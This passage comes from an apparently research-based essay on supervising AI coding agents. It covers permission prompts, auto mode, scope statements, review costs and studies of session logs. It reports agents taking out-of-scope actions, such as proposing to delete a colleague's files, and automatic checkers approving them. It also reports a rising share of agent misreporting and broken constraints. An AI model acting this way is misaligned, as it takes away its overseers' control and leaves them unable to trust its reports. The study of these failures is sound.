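The 61% includes anyone who waves through even one familiar, harmless type of action, which Wu and colleagues say can be reasonable. They didn't ask about allow-rules, which change how many prompts a person sees and which ones. The answers are self-reports, and people may overestimate their own attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read prompts carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a third said they had become less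 careful over time.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work, and 59% asked for at least one of three other things: the ability to see what agents do (35%), limit it (34%) or undo it (19%). One respondent wanted to decide what the agent could access "without having to supervise every action". However, only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

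### An approval experiment outside software

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested user approval with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email, a trip to the airport and the trip's aftermath. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

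One group approved every action. A second group decided only on actions that a model referred to them. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The group that approved every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions, the group with model review blocked 53.9%, and the group that wrote its own rules blocked only about 40%. Members of this last group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. Yet participants in all three groups said they had a high degree of control. Writing the rules may have reassured people without protecting them, but the study wasn't designed to test that explanation, and Yan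 assigned some later participants to this group without randomising.

People did far better here than in Anthropic's experiment, possibly because the prompts described each action in plain language, there were at most 18 of them, and the participants had no other work to do. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, which may also have kept people alert. Treating 13.6% as the limit of what people can catch would therefore be too pessimistic.

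The two experiments also measured different things. Nearly nine in ten people who approved every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many users would have welcomed it.

In the group with model review, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people still approved 46% of them.

### Limits that nobody stated

The 89% figure covers commands that almost anyone would recognise as dangerous, but many harmful actions are dangerous only because of something the user knows and hasn't said. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had an answer key listing what the agent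 was allowed to change.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions it approved | Permitted actions it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) |

In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't specify whose files. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

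The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The checkers approved 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 67–92% in a repeat of the original test. They also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents redid all the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code finished 94% of tasks correctly, up from 25%. Replacing the checker with a stronger model had brought no comparable gain.

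These tasks deliberately left the scope unclear, and the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than a user's own sentences often are. Even so, the result suggests that a written limit can be useful even if the software doesn't enforce it. Besides guiding the agent, it gives the checker a boundary to apply, and in these products the checker gets that boundary largely from what the user wrote.

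Stating the boundary is still weaker than enforcing it with a fixed rule, which would make no exception for actions that seem minor. In one run, Codex's checker classified 30 medium-risk actions as lacking proper authorisation but approved 16 of them, usually because it rated their effects as small or reversible.

### Fitting the limit to the harm

Some researchers are trying to make approval depend on what a command does rather than how it looks. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents Caper, which first runs each command in a disposable copy of the system and gives a model a short report of the effects. If the model rejects the command, Caper undoes it and gives the agent the reason. Caper had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes among seven systems on two benchmarks. This approach should work best for changes to files, because restoring files cannot recall an email that has been delivered.

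Experienced users already vary their limits with the stakes, saving human attention for a few actions that would be hard to undo. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) collects accounts from three satisfied corporate customers of Anthropic. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use auto mode for coding but have also written rules to block the most dangerous commands outright. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each step by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode never to approve messages to other people.

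Auto mode does little for the developer with the failing test. Rewriting two working files inside the project is neither destructive nor suspicious, and auto mode allows such edits without consulting its classifier. Claude Code's "ask" rules are a compromise between approving every edit and locking the other files, because they can require approval for particular files even when auto mode is on. The agent could then freely edit the file she named and would have to stop before touching another, so she would see one prompt instead of forty. But she would have to know that the setting exists, write the rule before the task and remember to remove it afterwards.

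## Whether step-by-step supervision repays its cost

When neither instructions nor settings keep an agent within bounds, the developer can watch it work and approve each edit. She may catch a mistake before the agent builds on it, but she also spends time checking every step it gets right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how many of them she notices, and how much harm those would have done.

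### How errors compound

Suppose that an agent gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and that the task takes twenty steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that all twenty go right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Early checks limit rework because later steps build on earlier ones. If the agent misjudges the cause of the failing test in step 3 and the developer finds out after step 20, she may have to throw away eighteen steps instead of the one she would have lost by finding out straight away.

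The table shows how much work different checking habits would save in this example, assuming that she never misses an error and the agent redoes everything since her last successful check.

| When she checks | Average steps the agent runs | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Only after step 20 | 56 | 3 |
| After every five steps | 26 | 5 |
| After every step | 21 | 21 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few extra checks. Checking every five steps instead of only at the end saves about 30 steps for two or three more checks. Checking every step saves only another five steps and takes 16 more checks. Reading five steps' work together often takes less than five times as long as reading one step's, because she has to work out the context only once. Compounding errors are therefore a good reason to check at intervals, but a weaker one to approve every action.

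People also miss errors. If the developer catches 17% of them, as testers did early in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, checking every step raises the chance of a flawless result from 36% to just 43%. If she catches 80%, the chance rises to 81%.

The 36% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is a simplification. An agent that misreads the request at the start may get every later step wrong. In an extreme case, 95% of runs would be flawless and the other 5% wrong from beginning to end. Each step would still be right 95% of the time, but the chance of a flawless run would be 95% instead of 36%, and a user who reviewed the agent's plan once could catch nearly every error that twenty checks would. Agents also repair some of their own mistakes, for instance when a command returns an error message, but they may become less reliable late in a long session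 if they lose track of earlier instructions. The 36% figure illustrates why small error rates matter in long tasks, but it doesn't predict how often a real agent will succeed.

### Working in increments

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers at one company use Cursor's agent. The developers worked on 33 open issues, such as bugs and requested features, in projects they had already contributed to. They sent the agent 269 prompts in total, over sessions of about an hour each.

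Some developers gave the agent the whole issue at once. Others divided it into parts and moved on only when they were satisfied with the previous part. Developers solved 83% of the issues they worked through in parts and 38% of those they handed over all at once. Working in parts took more prompts per issue (11.0 versus 7.0) but, after adjusting for success rates, fewer per solved issue (roughly 13 versus 18).

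These success rates are dated, because the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025 and most of the participants had never used a coding agent. Even for that time, the comparison is weak evidence that working in increments causes success. The developers chose their own approach, and those who could divide an issue sensibly may have understood it better. Those who worked in increments also read the existing code more often. Only 16 issues ended in success, so a few different outcomes would have changed the percentages considerably.

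Kumar and colleagues recorded how often participants did each activity but didn't analyse how long it took, because participants were thinking aloud. After 84% of prompts, participants followed the agent's work live, although Cursor let them do other things in the meantime. For 23% of prompts, they checked nothing further. When the agent had changed code, they read the changed lines 67% of the time and the agent's explanation 31% of the time.

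Some of this watching was defensive. One participant edited code alongside the agent, which then duplicated part of the fix. Another saw that the agent was on the wrong track but let it finish for fear of breaking something. By supervising the agent, these developers therefore lost the work they could have done while it ran, as well as the time they spent reading.

Developers also succeeded more often when they contributed code or knowledge. They solved 11 of the 14 issues for which they wrote some code themselves and five of the 15 for which they wrote none. They solved 14 of 22 when they gave the agent expert knowledge of the project and two of seven when they didn't. They did no better when they tested or debugged manually, solving 10 of 19 issues compared with six of 10 when they didn't. Again, the numbers are small, but they suggest that working in increments may have helped by giving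 developers more chances to contribute what they knew. Developers who only approve each edit are still interrupted but don't contribute that knowledge.

### Pushback and discarded code

Session logs show how often developers step in during ordinary work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection of shared coding sessions that several of the studies above used. The collection grew from 205 projects in April 2026 to 707 in September, when it contained almost 18,000 sessions. The table compares the two releases, using the April rates of interruption and pushback that Tang and colleagues quote.

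| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | 4.5% |
| Turns in which the user pushed back | 41% | 45.7% |
| Agent-written lines that survived into a commit | 44.3% | 59.4% |

A commit is a saved set of changes to a project. More of the agents' code survived in the later release, but the mix of projects and agents had also changed, so the rise doesn't prove that agents improved. Developers still objected to nearly half of the agents' responses. (The September figures for interruptions and pushback cover only Claude Code.)

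Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users mostly had to decide when to step in. They often did so when the agent had finished its plan and was about to start work. That transition was the last recorded action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, though it made up only 0.1% of all agent actions. This is a good time to catch a misreading because the agent hasn't yet built anything on it.

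Developers deleted 29.8% of the lines that agents wrote, and agents themselves rewrote most of the other lost lines. A deleted line isn't necessarily wasted effort, because it may have been a useful draft, or the developer's supervision may have served its purpose by catching a fault in it.

A high survival rate can also be a bad sign. Baumann and colleagues classify a session as vibe coding when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and as collaborative when it wrote some but less than 99%. More of the agent's code survived in vibe coding (65.0%) than in collaborative sessions (55.9%). But an automatic scanner found that vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative ones. Less careful review could explain both differences.

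Collaborative sessions were also quicker, with a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 committed lines compared with 10.7 for vibe coding. The logs can't show whether supervision saved time, although this difference seems to favour close involvement. The categories reflect who wrote the code, not how closely anyone watched, and users pushed back about equally often in both. The timing also leaves out pauses of more than two minutes with no logged activity from the user or the agent, so ten minutes spent silently reading the agent's changes would not count. Time spent writing code before or after the session is excluded too.

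### What the mistakes cost

When developers object to an agent's mistake, it has usually done little lasting damage. In 90.50% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the mistake took up the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did not materially harm the project or system. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work. These severity labels are rough, because the model that assigned them matched the experts' labels only 64% of the time.

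The rate of serious damage may be low because agents' mistakes are usually minor, or because developers stopped those mistakes before they became serious. Every episode in the study includes a developer's objection, so the study can't separate these explanations. The low rate therefore doesn't show that supervision is unnecessary.

Rare failures can also account for much of the total loss. Suppose each of the 14,587 or so episodes whose only harm was lost effort and trust took five minutes to sort out, and each of the 11 severe ones took 100 hours. The ordinary episodes would then take about 1,216 hours in total and the severe ones 1,100. These times are invented, but they show why a developer might reasonably ignore most of an agent's small edits while insisting on approving every deletion.

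In the logs, 1,504 episodes (9.33%) show a resolution. The outcome of the others is unknown, since people are more likely to report a problem than to report that it is resolved. In 91.49% of the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends on developers' oversight, but their 91.49% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because their method didn't count problems that agents noticed and fixed before anyone objected. The figure therefore doesn't show how rarely agents catch their own errors. It does suggest that when a visible problem gets fixed, the developer usually only has to send a message rather than finish the work by hand.

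### Less work that demands more attention

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, while 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of all respondents reported both.

These answers are compatible because an agent can take over hours of routine typing and leave the user with a shorter period of concentrated judgement, much as Bainbridge described in automated plants. The most demanding activities all involved checking someone else's work: reviewing unfamiliar code (59%), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and coping with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

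Most respondents who found supervision demanding still reported a lighter workload. Of the 128 who found at least five activities very demanding, 101 (79%) did, and the published totals imply that about 90% of the other respondents did. Demanding supervision may therefore reduce the benefit for some people.

In the same survey, 38% of developers said they did a task themselves when guiding and correcting an agent would take more effort. Their reports of a lighter workload therefore come partly from choosing suitable tasks, and might not hold if an employer required them to use agents for everything.

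There are also signs that supervision strains developers. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to say that agents had made their work less satisfying (a correlation of 0.34). The cause could run in either direction, because people who already dislike working with agents may find supervision more tiring. Most respondents (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

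### More output than anyone can read

Anthropic's staff have reached that point. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything these agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half of their working week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that for engineering and research it would take 424 hours a week, when a week has only 168. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, but no plausible speed would make full review possible.

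Much of this output is presumably intermediate material that nobody needs to read. But employees still have to decide what to look at, and the agents' requests don't help much. One engineer compared the agents to children for whom an unopened juice box is as urgent as a cut finger.

The agents also spend about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person's input, according to *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026), published by a company that sells a tool for managing requests for human input. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the same figure. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead describes it as 80% of session delays, which would be a much weaker finding if sessions had few delays.

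An idle agent isn't necessarily a problem. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Five agents waiting while an engineer does something more important may cost the company very little, but an engineer waiting to approve each agent's next step costs it a good deal. This weakens the case for constant checking, because some of the rework that early checks prevent would take only the agent's time. It doesn't eliminate that case, because someone still has to understand and sort out a long run that went wrong.

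Employees responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which includes monitoring groups of agents and building tools to make their work visible. Fortin reports that meta-work rose from 10% of the average employee's interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein puts the highest share, in infrastructure, at 29%. These figures measure sessions rather than working hours, and some meta-work should save attention later, such as building an agent that sorts other agents' requests before a person sees them. Still, the increase shows that supervision had become a substantial activity of its own, even at a company with strong reasons to make its agents easy to use.

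The company did produce much more code. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that commits per engineer had reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level, and that staff later deleted or reversed agent-written code about as often as human-written code. By that measure, quality held up even though nobody could have read all the code. But it misses faults that nobody has found yet. Commits are also a poor measure of value because agents can easily split or lengthen work. Engineers didn't adopt agents at random times, so other changes could explain part of the increase.

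### Total time with and without AI

From February to June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial to measure whether AI saves time after people have instructed it, waited for it, checked its work and corrected it. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers nevertheless believed that AI had sped them up, as Wu and colleagues note. Their mistake is a reason for caution about the 83% who reported a lighter workload, although a task can take longer and still feel like less work.

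METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates clearly differs from zero, and METR considers them unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged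 some people.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up. That seems right, but the trial can't show by how much, or what supervision contributed. Developers could lose time to reading if they check too much, or to repairs if they check too little. Finding the best amount would take the kind of experiment suggested earlier, in which only the number of checks varies.

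Even the time a task takes is difficult to measure, because some participants worked on an unrelated task while the agent ran and had trouble saying how long each had taken.

### When a single check pays for itself

Without such an experiment, a rough calculation can still help a user decide what to check. A check pays when

chance of harm × chance of catching it × loss > cost of checking.

Suppose a check takes ten seconds and losses are measured in seconds of the user's time. The expected loss per action is the chance of harm multiplied by the loss if harm occurs. If the user catches 17% of harmful actions, a check saves time on average only when the expected loss exceeds 10 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 59 seconds. If repeated prompts have lowered her detection rate to 5%, the threshold rises to 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 seconds. The table uses these thresholds to show how large a loss would justify a check.

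| Chance that the action is harmful | Loss needed at 17% detection | Loss needed at 5% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 20 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 hours | 56 hours |

Few single edits to code under version control meet these conditions, because the developer can usually restore the old version in a minute or two. But for a command that could destroy 100 hours of work, checking is worth the time at a 17% detection rate if the chance of that loss is more than about 1 in 6,100. At a 5% detection rate, the chance must be above 1 in 1,800.

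The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the prompt interrupts other work and takes up a minute of her time, the thresholds rise sixfold, to nearly six minutes and 20 minutes of expected loss. But the two detection rates come from people checking planted commands in somebody else's project. A developer who knows her code and reads a clear list of changes may do far better. If she catches 80% of the harmful changes, a ten-second prompt is worth her time once the expected loss reaches 12.5 seconds.

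The loss should also include only what she saves by catching the problem now. If an automatic test would reveal the same error five minutes later, she saves those five minutes and any extra repairs, not everything she would lose by shipping a broken product. She should also allow for the delay when she wrongly refuses a harmless action. The checks affect each other too, since a prompt that isn't worth reading can make her less attentive to the next one.

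For the failing test, approving forty edits at ten seconds each would take nearly seven minutes. The developer could instead spend a minute reviewing the plan, let the agent work, and then compare the list of changed files with her request, restoring any that shouldn't have changed. She would do better to save individual approvals for actions that are harder to undo, such as deleting data or sending a message to a customer.

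## Whether workarounds disappear as tools and models improve

The developer with the failing test may or may not still be supervising her agent in a few years, depending on why she does it now. If she types "change only this file" because the product has no setting for it, she will probably stop when the product gains one. If she types it because the model ignores her standing rules, a better model should make it unnecessary. If setting limits is an ordinary part of skilled work, she will probably keep doing it in some form, as she would with a capable colleague.

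The last prediction is hard to refute because almost any remaining effort can count as the same work in a new form. A fair test has to specify which effort should remain. Users should still have to decide what they want and judge whether they got it, but they shouldn't have to repeat an instruction the agent has already received, since a capable colleague wouldn't need it repeated.

Features and models also change at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. To isolate the effect of a new setting, a company could give it to a random half of its users, keep everyone on the same model, and count how often each half still typed the workaround it was meant to replace. Product histories, developers' accounts and usage trends are weaker evidence, but they cover more cases.

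### From habits to features

Several habits of early agent users now have a product feature that does much of the same job.

| Habit | Feature | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same instructions in every session | A rules file | Write the rules and delete outdated ones |
| Asking for a plan before any code | A plan mode, in which the agent can't edit files | Judge the plan |
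| Copying files before the agent starts | A record of changes that the product can undo | Notice that something went wrong |
| Making the same correction repeatedly | A hook, which is code that runs automatically at a set point, such as after every edit | Decide what to check, and set up the check |

All of these features existed by early 2026. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that began a new project in late August 2025 and included an AGENTS.md file from the start. The other three features are part of OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) described in March 2026. Other products may have had these features earlier.

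A feature that replaces a workaround can enforce what users could only request. OpenDev's plan mode, for example, enforces a request to plan first by giving the agent only tools for reading.

Workarounds can persist after a tool offers an alternative, as skipped permission prompts show. In March 2026, Anthropic presented auto mode as a middle option between maintaining a sandbox and turning off every prompt. In June, a quarter of interactive sessions still started with all checks off, and the share of users with handwritten allow-rules was still growing. This suggests that the lack of a middle option was not the only reason people bypassed the prompts. 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's data, adds that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

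This doesn't refute the idea that a control was missing, because auto mode was optional and some users may not have known about it or had access to it. The 62% is also cumulative, so it would stay high even if everyone had since stopped.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The default applies even to people who never look at their settings, so a later drop in bypassing would not show that users prefer auto mode. The number who switch back to manual approval, which takes one keyboard shortcut, would be better evidence of their preference.

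A new feature can also displace an older one. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) reports giving up plan mode in June and moving all work into auto mode. That is one user's experience, and many other developers were putting more effort into planning that summer.

### How developers automate their own supervision

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers with at least three years' experience. Each spent about 40 minutes using their usual agent on a task from their own project, then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers compared the diagrams with Sheridan's older framework for supervising machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. In that framework, a supervisor plans, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result.

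The developers' work had seven stages. They planned first, and the written plan usually served as the agent's instructions, so there was no separate teaching step. While the agent ran, they either monitored it or did something else as they waited. They then reviewed the finished work and, if they found a problem, either taught the agent by sending a correction or fixed the code themselves. Sometimes they finished by updating what the paper calls assets (rules files, documentation and other material the agent would reuse). Like Sheridan's supervisor, they learned from experience, but they also recorded what they learned for the agent to use.

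Park and colleagues had shown participants Sheridan's framework before the participants drew their own, which may have influenced the diagrams. To look beyond the 19 sessions, the researchers analysed 102 Reddit threads with 12,912 comments, posted between May and August 2026. In 30 of those threads, chosen at random, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, including 366 on review, 230 on updating assets, 204 on planning and 73 on monitoring. Because the researchers had selected the threads richest in such passages, these counts reflect what people discussed, not how they spent their time.

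One developer's rule for when to stop repeating an instruction was "that's not a prompting problem, that's a missing hook." Another got tired of writing the same review comments and built a linter, a program that checks code against fixed rules. A third told the agent to record each mistake in a file. One hook ran the most relevant test after every edit, alerting the agent to faults before it built on them.

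These examples support the view that users repeat themselves when a control is missing, since the developers stopped once they had one. But they had to build most of these checks themselves. A product can supply hooks, but its makers can't know which mistakes matter in a particular project.

The sentence from the failing test also remained in use, in a slightly more formal version. One developer recommended defining "done" before each task, for example as "this test passes and nothing outside file X changes". Rules files and hooks had not removed the need to say this, probably because file X is different for each task. The advice fits the view that stating limits is ordinary delegation, but it would also make sense if products still lacked an easy way to set a limit for one task.

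Park and colleagues didn't measure whether this preparation saves time. A hook pays for itself when

number of future repeats × time each repeat takes > time to build and maintain the hook.

If a repeated mistake wastes two minutes and a hook takes half an hour to write, the hook saves time after 15 mistakes. Some mistakes recur that often. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a failure the developer objected to, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Corrections may not carry over from one session to the next, although some projects may also be harder for agents.

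### Reminders at the moment of decision

Some products now repeat instructions on the user's behalf. OpenDev's first version put all its standing instructions in the system prompt, the text the model receives before the conversation begins. Bui describes an agent told to run tests after every edit. It complied at first but stopped after about 20 actions, even though the instruction was still in its working text. Bui observed this kind of lapse consistently in sessions with more than 15 actions.

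Before each call to the model, OpenDev checks for eight conditions, including a failed action that the agent hasn't retried, five or more consecutive reads, a second attempt at something the user has refused, and an attempt to finish with tasks still on the list. When one of these occurs, the software adds a short reminder about that problem, since repeating the entire system prompt would waste space.

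Some of the first reminders appeared at every step, and the agent got stuck responding to them, so Bui limited how often they appear. The reminder about unfinished tasks now appears at most twice, and the one about recovering from errors at most three times. A generic "try again" worked less well than specific advice, such as telling the agent to reread a file because it had changed.

OpenDev sends these reminders to the model as user messages because the model complied less when they were system instructions. The software thus sends almost exactly what an attentive user would have typed. Bui reports that the reminders fixed each kind of lapse but gives no compliance rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

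If reminders work, the user's repetition was partly a workaround for a weakness in the model, and better software can compensate for that weakness before the model improves. However, OpenDev's eight conditions are general, and they don't cover an agent that is about to edit a file a particular developer wanted left alone.

Two other systems try to make reminders more specific. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second agent keeps notes on requirements, failed commands and successful fixes, then decides before the main agent's next step whether to remind it of something. *Decision Context* (2026) presents a system that turns users' corrections into rules, records who each rule came from and where it applies, and gives the agent the rule when it faces a relevant decision. A security analyst, for example, might keep telling an agent to check access policies before network settings. The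 system could end this repetition, but someone still has to make the first correction and notice if the rule is later applied too widely.

### Harness engineering at OpenAI

Lopopolo's team deliberately gave up one common workaround, fixing the code by hand. Over five months, three engineers, later seven, built an internal product of about a million lines, all written by Codex. They estimated that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long.

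Progress was slow at first. Lopopolo blames an "underspecified" environment, in which the agent lacked the tools and structure it needed, rather than the model's ability. When something failed, the engineers almost always looked for what was missing and had Codex build it, rather than telling the agent to try harder. For instance, they gave the agent access to the running app and its logs so it could reproduce faults and check its own fixes.

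The team's first rules file was one large document. It failed because it took up space the agent needed for the task, went out of date, and marked so many things as important that none stood out. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that pointed the agent to more detailed documents. When a written rule still didn't work, they turned it into an automatic check and put instructions for the agent to fix the problem in the error message.

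The engineers also used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. They replaced this with written principles and background agents that regularly look for violations and propose fixes. An engineer can review most of these fixes in under a minute.

This is the clearest case of a workaround that largely ended after a team built a replacement. The engineers still set priorities, turned users' feedback into requirements, and decided whether the results were good enough, which is the work that should remain if the fourth reading is right. But the team worked at the company that makes the agent and started with an empty project, and Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results without a similar investment. A commentary also titled *Harness Engineering* argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not eliminate it.

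Readers of the account can't separate the effect of the team's tools from that of any newer models that arrived during those months. The account also doesn't show how coherent the code will remain over several years.

### Fewer failures and a different mix

If weak models cause many workarounds, the failures behind them should become rarer as models improve. Two of the large collections of failures span a long enough period to test this.

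In the Reddit reports collected by Mittal and colleagues, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of all reported failures between January 2025 and June 2026. The share involving poor stopping and wasted resources, which includes agents that keep running without making progress, rose by an average of 0.60 percentage points a month, or about ten points over the period.

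Some of that rise is automatic because shares must add up to 100%. If failures to follow instructions had become less common and nothing else had changed, every other group's share would have grown by about 16%. A group that started at 24% would have reached 28%, a rise of four points rather than ten. To explain the rest, Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, users gave them larger tasks, which offer more opportunities to waste time and money. If so, users would spend less effort rewording requests and more on setting time limits and budgets.

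Tang and colleagues measured both the kinds of failures and how often they occurred. In their fitted trend, failure episodes per user message fell by about 0.12 from February 2025 to April 2026. More of the later sessions came from command-line agents, which had 0.051 episodes per message, compared with 0.132 for agents in code editors. But even a complete switch from editors to the command line would have lowered the rate by only about 0.08. At least some of the decline therefore probably reflects better agents, or users who had learned to work with them.

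Faulty code and wrong diagnoses of technical problems also fell as a share of episodes. Since the overall rate of episodes fell too, both must have become rarer per message, as one would expect from better models.

Broken constraints and misreporting grew as a share of failures, but they may not have become more frequent. For example, if failures fell from 20 to 8 per 100 messages while the share involving broken constraints rose from 30% to 45%, broken constraints would still have fallen from 6 to 3.6 per 100 messages. The share involving broken constraints rose among both editor and command-line agents. The increase in misreporting was not statistically significant in either group alone, so the shift towards command-line agents, which misreport more often, may explain much of the overall increase.

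Tang and colleagues think the mix may have changed because training rewards writing correct code more than following a developer's limits or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure. If so, better models will reduce the need to debug an agent's code sooner than the need to restrict the agent and check its reports.

Failures to follow instructions became a smaller share of the Reddit complaints but a larger share of the episodes in the logs. Tang and colleagues had no category for runaway agents, but leaving those failures out of the Reddit data doesn't remove the difference, because the share for instructions and plans still falls from roughly 41% to 31%. A more likely reason is that people post about what seems worth telling others. An agent that ignores a rule may no longer seem worth posting about, though the developer still objects when it happens. If so, the Reddit trend exaggerates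 the improvement.

### What experienced users do differently

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy, new Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

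Anthropic concludes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

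This looks like skilled work changing form, but the interruption figures are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem, because Anthropic counted interruptions per turn and a turn can contain one action or a hundred. If experienced users' turns contained 1.8 times as many actions, the rate would rise from 5% to 9% even if those users were no more likely to interrupt any given action.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with better models and tools reducing the need for supervision. These figures don't contradict the others, which compare new users with experienced ones rather than one period with another.

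The study also found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. They grew steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model. The company infers that the growth came from users increasingly trusting the agent with more ambitious work, as well as from better models.

### Skill, harder tasks, habit or a different group of users

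The best evidence for the role of user skill comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of Claude Code sessions. A model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. The agent took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. If experts give clearer directions, they can reasonably let the agent do more between checks.

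However, much of the difference in actions may come from who the experts are and what they work on. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% more actions, or 41% in total, compared with 140% in the raw figures. The model that rated users' expertise also based its ratings partly on whether they corrected the agent, so the measure already includes some supervision.

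Harder tasks usually need more human input, so they could explain the rise in interruptions without any change in skill. The work did change between October 2025 and April 2026, as the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% and the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. A developer could therefore have fewer problems with each kind of task and still supervise as much as before, because she now delegates work she used to do herself.

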